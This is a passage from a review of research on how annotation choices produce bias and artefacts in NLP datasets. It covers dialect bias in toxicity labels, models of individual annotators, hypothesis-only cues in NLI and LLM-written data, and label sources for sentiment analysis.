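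The tweets were the same in all three groups, so the difference must come from the annotators. It is less clear which answers are better. Annotators who know that an author speaks AAVE may understand the tweet correctly, or, as Sap and colleagues suggest, they may be anxious not to seem prejudiced. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and the experiment did not compare their answers with those of AAVE speakers.

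Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber also trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets in 2019 and found racial bias in all five, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The classifiers from these studies are now outdated, but the dialect gap persists in LLMs. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found that 18 of 19 LLMs rated the same messages as more toxic in AAVE than in standard English.

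### Stereotypes about the people mentioned

Bias can also concern the people a text is about. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for stereotypes in individual annotators, majority labels and trained classifiers. They used posts from the social network Gab and a theory from social psychology that people stereotype groups mainly by warmth and competence.

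In the first study, 857 Americans rated a typical member of each of eight groups, such as Muslims, women and communists, and then labelled 56 posts that mentioned these groups. Participants marked about 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point of competence they gave it, on a scale of 1 to 8, apparently because they were slightly more willing to defend groups they respected.

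The second study used 27,665 posts from Gab that 18 trained annotators had already labelled. Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes by how closely a language model trained on Wikipedia associated the name of a group with words for warmth and competence. As in the first study, annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores. But the majority label was more often "hateful" for posts about groups stereotyped as less competent, which is the opposite of what the first study found. One possible reason is that the annotators were mostly young, educated liberals who had learned about the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups. Another is that the labels were right, since people on Gab may attack those groups more.

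In the third study, the researchers trained three types of classifier on these posts, 100 times each with different random samples. All three flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups that the language model associated with coldness and incompetence. One type flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" and only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist", although some groups appeared in very few posts. The hateful posts that the classifiers missed showed no consistent pattern across the three types.

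The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The false positives follow stereotypes, but the results don't show that the annotators' stereotypes caused them. If Gab users often attack a group, its name will appear in many posts correctly labelled as hateful, and a classifier may then treat the name itself as a sign of hate.

Later work on a larger dataset suggests that no single account of annotator bias will fit every group. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analysed about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 annotators, and compared how people with and without a given trait labelled the same posts. They found widespread differences, which varied in strength with the traits of both the annotator and the target. LLMs told to answer as people with those traits were also biased, but in different ways from the people they were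 imitating.

### Modelling each annotator separately

A majority vote discards who gave which label, and this can make the training data contradictory. Suppose two groups of annotators each label a different post containing the same insult. If most of the first group find the insult hateful and most of the second do not, the posts get opposite labels, even though every annotator was consistent.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a classifier to predict each annotator's labels separately. A shared neural network turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator uses that list to predict that person's label. During training, the program compares each prediction with the annotator's actual label and ignores predictions for annotators who didn't label the post. All the labels improve the shared network, so the predictions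 for each annotator also benefit from posts that person never read. To get a single label for a new post, the program predicts each annotator's label and takes a majority vote.

They tested the method on the same 27,665 Gab posts. A standard classifier trained on majority labels had an F1 score of 57.3 (out of 100). The new one scored 59.5 and took about 9% longer to train. Training a separate classifier for each annotator took nearly eight times as long as training the standard one and scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts. The new classifier's improvement came from raising fewer false alarms, which increased precision from 49.5% to 59.0%, but it also missed more hate speech, and recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%. Many of the false alarms it avoided were harmless posts that contained slurs or the names of social groups.

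On a second dataset, which 82 people had labelled for emotions, the method beat the standard classifier on two of the six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four of the six, but the margins were mostly within the variation between runs. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) similarly reports that in later work, modelling individual annotators does about as well as majority voting and sometimes better.

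The method is more clearly useful for showing where people would disagree. On the Gab posts, the split among the predicted labels matched the disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of a classifier's confidence. The split, measured from 0 (unanimous) to 0.25 (evenly split), averaged 0.049 when the final label was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could therefore send posts with a large split to human moderators.

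Training a separate output for each annotator scales poorly to thousands of crowdworkers who label a few posts each. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead group annotators who tend to agree on the texts they share, and train one output per group. For example, the 11 annotators in their data on the sentiment of Nigerian Pidgin tweets form three groups. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, they report better results than with either majority labels or individual annotators. But they score the predictions against majority labels, so the results show that the method predicts the majority well but provide little evidence about whether it preserves anyone else's view.

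In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 15 algorithms predicted individual annotators' ratings on 46 datasets. The more an annotator disagreed with others, the worse the predictions were. On a 100-point scale, an increase of one standard deviation in disagreement added about 250 to the mean squared error, which would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The number of ratings an annotator had supplied made no significant difference.

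So these methods work least well for the people whose views they are meant to preserve. Carelessness may explain part of this, because careless annotators also disagree with everyone and their mistakes are unpredictable. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not separate carelessness from unusual opinions. Their result suggests that collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough, but they compared existing annotators and did not test the effect of getting more labels from the same person.

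Even a classifier that perfectly predicted every annotator's label would need a rule for combining the predictions. Suppose a dataset has 18 annotators, 6 of whom speak AAVE, and the classifier predicts that 1 of those 6 and 9 of the other 12 would call a post toxic. Under a simple majority vote, the label is toxic, by 10 to 8. If the two groups count equally, the average is 46%, so the label is harmless. If only AAVE speakers count, on the grounds that they understand the post best, the label is harmless by 5 to 1.

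A majority vote is one such choice, and it favours whichever group supplied more annotators. It can also outvote minority views that would have prevailed before, because a post that three people once labelled now gets a predicted vote from all 18 annotators, and a view held by a minority of the 18 will sometimes be the majority view among those three. Weighting the annotators is not inherently safer. Davani and colleagues warn that developers who choose weights to match majority labels more closely may exclude dissenting annotators altogether.

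Some researchers make the choice openly. In "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the classifier predicts the verdict of a jury with a stated composition, as Belay and colleagues describe. This requires personal information about the annotators, which most datasets lack. Other projects make the choice less visibly. In one collection of hate speech in African languages that Belay and colleagues mention, some posts had four annotators, and the collection's creators labelled a post "hate" when the annotators split two against two.

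## Annotation artefacts: cues left by the way a dataset was made

An annotation artefact is a feature that texts with the same label share and that predicts the label only because of how people built the dataset. A classifier can wrongly learn to rely on such a feature even when every label is correct.

The best-studied cases come from natural language inference, where the label records whether sentence A implies sentence B, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" implies "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and neither implies nor contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

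A widely used dataset for this task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has more than 550,000 pairs. Sentence A in each pair is a caption from a photograph on Flickr. For each caption, crowdworkers wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They were therefore writing text to fit a label, whereas annotators usually choose a label for existing text. As a result, any habit that workers had when writing false sentences became a pattern in the examples labelled "contradiction".

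### Guessing the label from half the pair

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested for such habits by training a simple classifier on sentence B alone, using only its words and pairs of adjacent words. Nobody could do the task properly this way, because nobody can tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" is true without knowing which scene it describes. Yet the classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose A sentences come from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations, it labelled about 53% correctly, compared with 35% for guessing.

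The telltale words suggest how the workers wrote their sentences. To contradict a caption quickly, they often negated it, so "nobody" and "no" became strong signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" was also a sign of contradiction, since someone who is asleep can't be doing whatever the caption describes. So was "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For true sentences, workers replaced details with general words such as "animal" or "instrument". For sentences that might be true, they added a reason or a description, using words like "because" and "tall". Length was also a cue. About half of the sentences with five words or fewer were implied by the caption, and about half of those with twelve or more were neither implied nor contradicted by it.

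Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | How sentence B was made | Classifier given only B | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote it to order | 69.0% | 34.3% |
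| MultiNLI | Workers wrote it to order | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | A program replaced words in A | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The largest relative gains were on the two datasets whose sentences workers had written on request, but datasets made with programs also contain cues. In FN+, a bad replacement often made sentence B ungrammatical as well as false. Poliak and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 88% of the sentences the classifier had correctly labelled as implied were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not implied.

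SPR contains a different kind of cue. Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label its sentences "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" without reading sentence A. This cue isn't an artefact, because it also holds outside the dataset. A high score on half the pair therefore shows that there is a cue, but someone still has to examine it to decide whether it is legitimate. The test also needs an input with two parts, so it can't be used on a single review labelled for sentiment.

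### Why high test accuracy hides artefacts

Dataset creators usually collect all the items the same way and then set some aside for testing. The test items therefore contain the same cues as the training items, and a classifier that relies on those cues does well on both.

Suppose the wording of sentence B reveals the label for 60% of the pairs in a test set. A classifier that has learned these cues labels all of those pairs correctly and 70% of the others, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 70% = 88%. A second classifier ignores the cues and labels 80% of all pairs correctly. The first classifier scores higher on the test, but on new pairs without the cues its accuracy would fall to 70%, while the second classifier's would stay at 80%.

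Gururangan and colleagues tested three of the best classifiers of the time for this effect. All three used both sentences. The most accurate got 86.5% of the SNLI test pairs right. It got 93.4% on the pairs that the simple classifier had labelled correctly from sentence B alone, but only 72.7% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress.

That conclusion seems right, but 72.7% probably understates what the classifier could do without cues. In many of the harder pairs, the cues point to the wrong label, and a classifier that used only those cues would get nearly all of them wrong. Getting almost three quarters of the harder pairs right is good evidence that the classifier also used sentence A.

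### Traces of writers and instructions

A few people often write most of a dataset, and their writing habits can become cues too. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and CommonsenseQA on everyday knowledge. The last two involve answering questions rather than labelling texts, but a model can learn cues from the wording in the same way.

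"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" (Geva et al., 2019) found that telling a language model who had written each item raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, although the writer's identity should have no bearing on the answer. A model could also often identify the writer from the wording, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA.

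They then tested models on items written by people who hadn't written any of the training items. For five groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random samples of the same size. The results for the other two datasets were mixed.

Geva and colleagues tested whether some people simply write harder questions. They took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's items from the test set into the training set, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The move should have made little difference if the questions were just hard, so the model had benefited from learning how that person wrote. Accuracy changed only marginally in MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 items. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training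 and test items.

Some annotator habits come from saving effort. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded their time and keystrokes. They measured signs of shortcuts, such as working quickly, copying phrases from the passage, and writing the correct answer before the wrong ones. They also ran language models on the questions with part of the material removed. Without the passage, a model answered 42% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

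Questions from the workers who took the most shortcuts were generally easier to answer from incomplete material. They were also worse training data. A model trained on questions from workers who scored high on a combined measure of shortcuts answered 83.4% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 86.9% for a model trained on questions from randomly chosen workers. Workers did not take noticeably more shortcuts as they went on, but they wrote only about 17 questions each on average, which may be too few to tire anyone.

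Instructions can influence all the workers at once. The example of the two dogs comes from SNLI's guidelines, and Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs that a sentence was true. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in 14 datasets, most of them question-answering datasets. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of wording, and about 61% of the items workers wrote had it too. In one set of questions about how long events last, all three examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

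People may use "How long" to ask about duration even without seeing examples, so Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions from instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For another task, the figures for "What is the name" were 32% and 8%. These figures are rough because there were only ten participants, but they suggest that the examples made already common phrases much more common.

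The patterns also inflated test scores somewhat. Across seven of the datasets, smaller language models averaged an F1 score of 56.4 (out of 100) on items with the pattern and 52.4 on items without it. For larger models of the same type, the scores were 54.8 and 53.4. Having different people write the test items would not solve this, because they would read the same instructions.

### Replacing the workers with LLMs

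Having an LLM write the sentences instead of crowdworkers does not necessarily avoid artefacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions as SNLI's workers. Each LLM wrote new B sentences for a third of the captions in the training set. Proebsting and Poliak then trained classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model, on sentence B alone. The classifiers were 72% accurate on the human-written sentences and between 86% and 96% accurate on the LLM-written ones.

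They also tested each classifier on the other sources. The accuracies in the table, which covers every combination, come from an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%.

| Trained on sentences by | Tested on workers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
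|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

In samples of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the workers'. GPT-4's data would therefore have scored slightly higher on an ordinary check of label quality, even though its labels were much easier to guess without sentence A.

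The classifier trained on the workers' sentences did better on GPT-4's sentences than on new ones by the workers. GPT-4's sentences must therefore have contained many of the same cues, and more regularly. The true ones often contained general words such as "person" and "outdoors", and the false ones often mentioned sleeping or cats. They also showed similar gender stereotypes to the workers' sentences. Sentences about women tended to mention baking and shopping, and sentences about men tended to mention football.

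It's less clear whether GPT-4 learned these habits from people. It may have picked them up from human writing, possibly including SNLI itself, or the same instructions may have led it to write in the same way. Its sentences shared few words with the workers' sentences for the same captions, so it had not simply copied them. The example in the instructions did affect the LLMs' word choices. In Llama 2's data, "catch" was a sign of a sentence that might be true, and in Mistral's, "couch" was a sign of a false one.

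Other cues were new. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Repeated phrases like these help explain why the classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences scored 96% on GPT-4's writing but only 65% on the workers'. A simpler classifier that used just ten words scored more than 60% on each LLM's data but did barely better than guessing on the workers'.

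A likely reason is that SNLI had many writers, whose different habits partly offset one another. A dataset from one LLM is more like the work of a single annotator who wrote every example. Consistency is useful in a classifier, but here it made the labels easier to guess.

These three LLMs date from 2023, and they were at a disadvantage because each request was separate. GPT-4 had no record of having used the swimming pool before, whereas the workers could read advice not to reuse sentences. Newer models, or prompts that ask for variety, might give better results. It's also uncertain how much the cues would harm a classifier that is given both sentences. Proebsting and Poliak cite a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger, which found that such classifiers do use sentence A, even though they could score well without it.

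### Removing artefacts and their effects

Deleting the items whose labels are easy to guess can create new artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels, since it then appears only with them. Deletion also removes examples that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing the cues across labels instead. Rewriting film reviews to reverse their sentiment follows the same idea.

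Changing how people write the items is difficult too. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) describes new writing procedures that made labels harder to guess from sentence B, but this may be only because the data were worse overall.

Product-of-experts training keeps the dataset as it is but changes what the classifier learns from it. The researcher first trains a biased classifier, for example on sentence B alone. While the main classifier is being trained, the program multiplies the two classifiers' probabilities for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1. It then adjusts the main classifier to reduce the error of the combined prediction.

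Suppose the biased classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 90% because sentence B contains "nobody", and gives the other two labels 5% each. The main classifier has learned nothing yet and gives each label a third, so the combination also gives "contradiction" 90%. If that is the right label, the error is small and the main classifier hardly changes, so it learns little from the word "nobody". If another label is right, the combination has given it only 5%, so the error is large and the main classifier changes a lot. After training, the researcher discards the biased classifier and uses only the main one.

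Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, tried a simpler version on SNLI, which gives each training pair a weight:

weight = 1 ÷ confidence^1.5

Confidence is the highest probability that the biased classifier gives to any label. A pair with 40% confidence counts about 3.4 times as much as one with 90%. The method reduced the main classifier's agreement with the biased classifier from 49.85% to 45.00%, and reduced its accuracy only from 89.3% to 89.1%.

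It's hard to tell how much of an improvement this is. Even a perfect classifier would agree with the biased one whenever the biased one was right, and Mathew gives the biased classifier's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. On 150 test pairs with a negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. The weights also don't depend on whether the biased classifier is right, so they reduce the influence of pairs in which "nobody" is misleading, which are the pairs that would best teach the main classifier not to rely on that word.

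These methods require researchers to know roughly where the cues are. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. An LLM reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any text. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. It then tests whether a trained classifier depends on them. GPT-4o edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second LLM checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls enough, the pattern counts as exploited. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

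On MultiNLI, the program reduced 625 proposals to 10 patterns. A classifier based on BERT exploited 9 of them, and one based on its 2019 successor, RoBERTa, exploited 6. Removing words the two sentences shared lowered BERT's probability for "implied" by about 15 percentage points, and removing negation from sentence B lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by about 8.

The pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the test for both classifiers. It combined words like "always" in sentence A with words like "never" in sentence B. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that classifiers don't necessarily use strong associations in the data. The principle is sound, but this pattern may not be a good example, because removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have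 been too few examples to confirm the effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to train classifiers that relied on them less. They tested these on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words don't reveal the answer. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". The ordinary BERT classifier scored 52.4%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A version of product-of-experts training raised this to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI's own test by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa rose from 74.5% to 78.6%, so switching from BERT to RoBERTa helped more than the special training.

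They also applied the program to online comments labelled for toxicity. Six of the ten patterns it found involved names of groups, such as religions or races. Another was the use of insults like "idiot" and "stupid", which are a good reason to call a comment toxic. So the program can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but people still have to decide whether the pattern is an artefact.

Ravuru and Srivastava got the best results on these comments by retraining only the last layer of the BERT classifier, using samples in which the patterns no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Product-of-experts training raised the lowest accuracy only to 66.0%.

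On two sets of film reviews, the patterns were words of praise and criticism, such as "superb" and "stupid". Removing them while keeping the review's sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, so none of those tested counted as exploited. BERT may still use such words, since an edit that keeps the sentiment will often have to replace "superb" with other praise. The reviews may also contain other artefacts, because the program can find only patterns that a line of code can express and would miss cues such as a review's topic or style.

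## How training data shape errors in sentiment analysis

A sentiment label can come from a word list, a star rating, an emoticon, a reader or the author. Each source measures something slightly different from the sentiment of the text, and a classifier trained on its labels reproduces the difference.

### Word lists made for other subjects

Word lists cause errors when a text uses a listed word in a different sense. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested the negative words in the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a general list that finance researchers often used to measure the tone of company documents. They counted these words in 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Words that are not usually negative in a financial report made up 73.8% of the count. Six of them ("tax", "costs", "capital", "cost", "expense"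 and "expenses") accounted for 23%. The list also includes "vice", which in these reports usually refers to vice-presidents.

Counting words like "costs" as negative mostly adds noise. Every company has costs, and the number of times a report mentions them has little to do with whether the news is bad. "Mine" causes a different problem, because only some companies have mines. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, that one word made up over a quarter of the negative count. "Cancer" was the tenth most common negative word in the reports of drug companies, and "crude" the seventh most common for oil companies. The word list therefore makes the reports of whole industries look negative. A researcher who used it to test whether negative reports precede falling share prices might mistake a bad year for mining shares for evidence of a link.

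Loughran and McDonald made their own list of 2,337 negative words by judging how companies use each word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports. About half of the words are also on the Harvard list. The additions include "restated", "litigation" and "misstatement".

To compare the two lists, they used share prices rather than annotators' judgments, measuring how each company's shares performed against the market in the four days from the filing of its report. When they sorted the reports into five groups by the proportion of Harvard negative words they contained, returns showed no pattern. With the new list, reports with more negative words tended to have lower returns. The correlation for individual reports was very weak (−0.021, against −0.004 for the Harvard list), but share prices respond to much more than wording.

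Changing how the words are weighted also helped. Loughran and McDonald gave each word in a report the weight

weight = (1 + log of its count) ÷ (1 + log of the report's average word count) × log(all reports ÷ reports containing the word)

The last term multiplies a word's weight by about 0.11 if the word appears in 90% of reports and by about 4.6 if it appears in 1%. Words found in nearly all reports, such as "costs", therefore have little effect, and the two lists gave similar results. Weighting seems less likely to help with "mine", because words that are common in one industry and rare elsewhere get high weights.

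Researchers have continued to make specialised word lists. In *Sentiment Analysis of Economic Text*, Barbaglia, Consoli and colleagues (2024) had people score economic terms from −1 to 1, and they report that their list classifies words more accurately than earlier ones. But even a specialised list can't give "increase" a single suitable score, because the word is good news before "revenues" and bad news before "costs".

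### Star ratings and emoticons

Many sentiment datasets consist of online reviews labelled by their star ratings, so nobody has to be paid to read and label them. Four or five stars count as positive and one or two as negative. But the stars rate the product, and the text may not match them. A customer who loves a lamp may give it five stars and spend most of the review complaining about the delivery. Researchers also often leave out three-star reviews, so the classifier is trained on few of the texts that are hardest to label.

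Researchers have used emoticons to label tweets for training sentiment classifiers. They label a tweet with a smiling face as positive and one with a frowning face as negative, then delete the emoticon before training. The labels are wrong when the smile is ironic or softens a complaint, and the examples come only from people who use emoticons.

The mismatch between stars and text complicates a comparison of languages by Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*. They had three LLMs label 250 positive and 250 negative Amazon reviews in each of two languages, French and Japanese. They also tested mDeBERTa, an encoder model, which analyses text but does not generate it. It labelled each review by judging whether the review implied "The sentiment is positive" or "The sentiment is negative". It had learned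 to judge implication partly from the MultiNLI dataset. The table gives the share of reviews each model labelled correctly.

| Model | French, positive | French, negative | Japanese, positive | Japanese, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.6% | 99.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| mDeBERTa | 92.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 84.4% |

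All three LLMs leaned negative in French. mDeBERTa showed no lean in French but leaned positive in Japanese, where it labelled 39 of the 250 negative reviews positive. Nearly all of those 39 criticised the product indirectly or included some praise, such as saying the design was good before describing a fault. The LLMs labelled more than 80% of these 39 reviews correctly.

Rajiv and colleagues conclude that a company relying on LLMs would undercount positive French reviews by 5 to 8 percentage points. Those figures are the gaps between each LLM's accuracy on positive reviews and its accuracy on negative ones, but the undercount also depends on the share of reviews that are positive. In this evenly split sample, GPT-5.4 labelled 231 of the 500 reviews positive although 250 were, an undercount of 3.8 points. If 90% of the reviews had been positive, its undercount would have been 7.5 points.

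It's also debatable whether the LLMs were wrong. Between 67% and 79% of the positive French reviews they missed contained a word such as "mais" (but) or "problème". These were reviews by satisfied customers who mentioned a fault, and the LLMs had to label them either positive or negative. A human reader who couldn't see the star ratings might have made some of the same choices. Rajiv and colleagues looked closely only at the misclassified reviews, so they can't say how often "mais" appears in the ones the LLMs got right.

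A company that used a second LLM to check the first would have missed most of these errors, because the three LLMs agreed with each other about 98% of the time.

### Topic words that stand in for sentiment

Classifiers trained on reviews can also mistake a topic for a sentiment. If horror films tend to get low ratings, a classifier may learn that "horror" is a negative word and score a glowing review of a horror film too low. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried to break such links by having crowdworkers reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 IMDb film reviews while keeping each review coherent and changing nothing else. One worker changed a film's "worst" scene to its "wildest" and its rating from 3 stars to 8.

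A simple word-count classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews labelled 80% of new originals correctly but only 51% of the rewritten reviews, about the same as guessing. A small neural network's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 55.7%. BERT's fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%, perhaps because it had already been trained on a large amount of other text.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on both versions of each review. The table compares these with classifiers trained on the same number of reviews (3,400), all originals.

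| Classifier | Trained on | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Word counts | Both versions | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Small neural network | Originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| Small neural network | Both versions | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | Both versions | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Training on both the original and reversed reviews works because the workers kept words like "horror" when they reversed a review's sentiment. Suppose 100 of the original reviews contain "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. Reversing them adds 70 positive and 30 negative reviews that also contain the word. It now appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts sentiment. "Romantic", which the simple classifiers had treated as a sign of praise, lost its influence in the same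 way.

Topic words explain only part of the low accuracy on rewrites. A rewritten review keeps most of its original wording, and some workers reversed a review's sentiment by putting its praise in sarcastic quotation marks, which a program that counts words can't detect. To test how well the unedited text predicts sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the passages that the workers had changed and trained classifiers on what was left. The word-count classifier was 57.8% accurate, so the unedited text contained only fairly weak cues. The rewriting also left traces, because BERT could distinguish originals from rewrites 77.3% of the time.

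Results on other kinds of text are better evidence that the method helps. BERT scored higher when trained on both versions than when trained only on originals: 85.1% versus 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% versus 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% versus 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Training on both versions gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of classifier and these three sources.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain when the method fails. A word that nobody edits loses its influence on the classifier, whether or not it was misleading. If workers reversed every review by swapping only adjectives, "horror" would stop predicting sentiment, but so would "waste" in "a waste of two hours". In Joshi and He's simplified mathematical model, when the legitimate and misleading cues are equally strong, training with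 the rewrites produces larger errors than training without them if the edits cover less than about 77% of the legitimate signal.

They found the same problem in real data, though in natural language inference and yes-or-no questions rather than sentiment analysis. In one test, they trained a classifier on inference examples that workers had rewritten only by inserting words. It labelled 79% of new examples of that kind correctly, compared with 75% for a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But on examples that workers had rewritten by changing a negation, it labelled only 55% correctly, compared with 69% for the other classifier.

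Using more kinds of edit helped, but ordinary inference data worked better than rewrites when there were more than about 2,000 training examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman's *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had also found that rewrites had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data.

Rewriting can even strengthen an artefact. Joshi and He found that the rewrites made negation an even stronger sign of contradiction in SNLI. Classifiers trained with rewrites were 55.7% accurate on MultiNLI pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for those trained on ordinary examples.

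For sentiment, the gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp came from classifiers trained on only 3,400 examples. The gains might shrink with more data, as they did for inference.

### Readers as the source of labels

Most texts come without stars or emoticons, so researchers pay people to label their sentiment. In *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021), van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes compared the main methods available before LLMs on a single set of Dutch economic headlines. Trained annotators and crowdworkers did best. Machine learning, especially with neural networks, did substantially better than word lists but worse than people. None of the word lists came close to an acceptable level of validity.

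*What's the Tone?* (Boukes and colleagues, 2019) also found ready-made word lists mostly unreliable for Dutch economic news. A small list made for the task did no worse than large established ones. The number of relevant words in a list mattered more than the number of emotional words, which fits what Loughran and McDonald found in company reports.

LLMs have since overtaken human annotators, at least in consistency. In *Comparing large Language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025), 33 people and several LLMs, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1, labeled 100 texts. The LLMs agreed with each other about sentiment more than the people did, and most gave stable answers when tested at three different times. There was little agreement about sarcasm within either group.

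The people also rated the texts as more emotionally intense than the LLMs did. Bojić and colleagues conclude that judging intensity still requires human expertise. That may be right, but comparing the two sets of ratings can't show whether the people's were too high or the LLMs' were too low.

Whether this matters depends on what the label is for. Someone studying how economic news affects the public may want to know how readers react to a headline. But someone labeling personal messages usually wants to know how the writers feel, which readers can only infer.

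### Asking the authors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well readers make that inference. They collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who labelled each of their own posts with every emotion it expressed, choosing from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people and five LLMs then labelled each post from the same list. Three of the six people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. The table shows how well their labels and the LLMs' matched the writers' own, averaged across the emotions.

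| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

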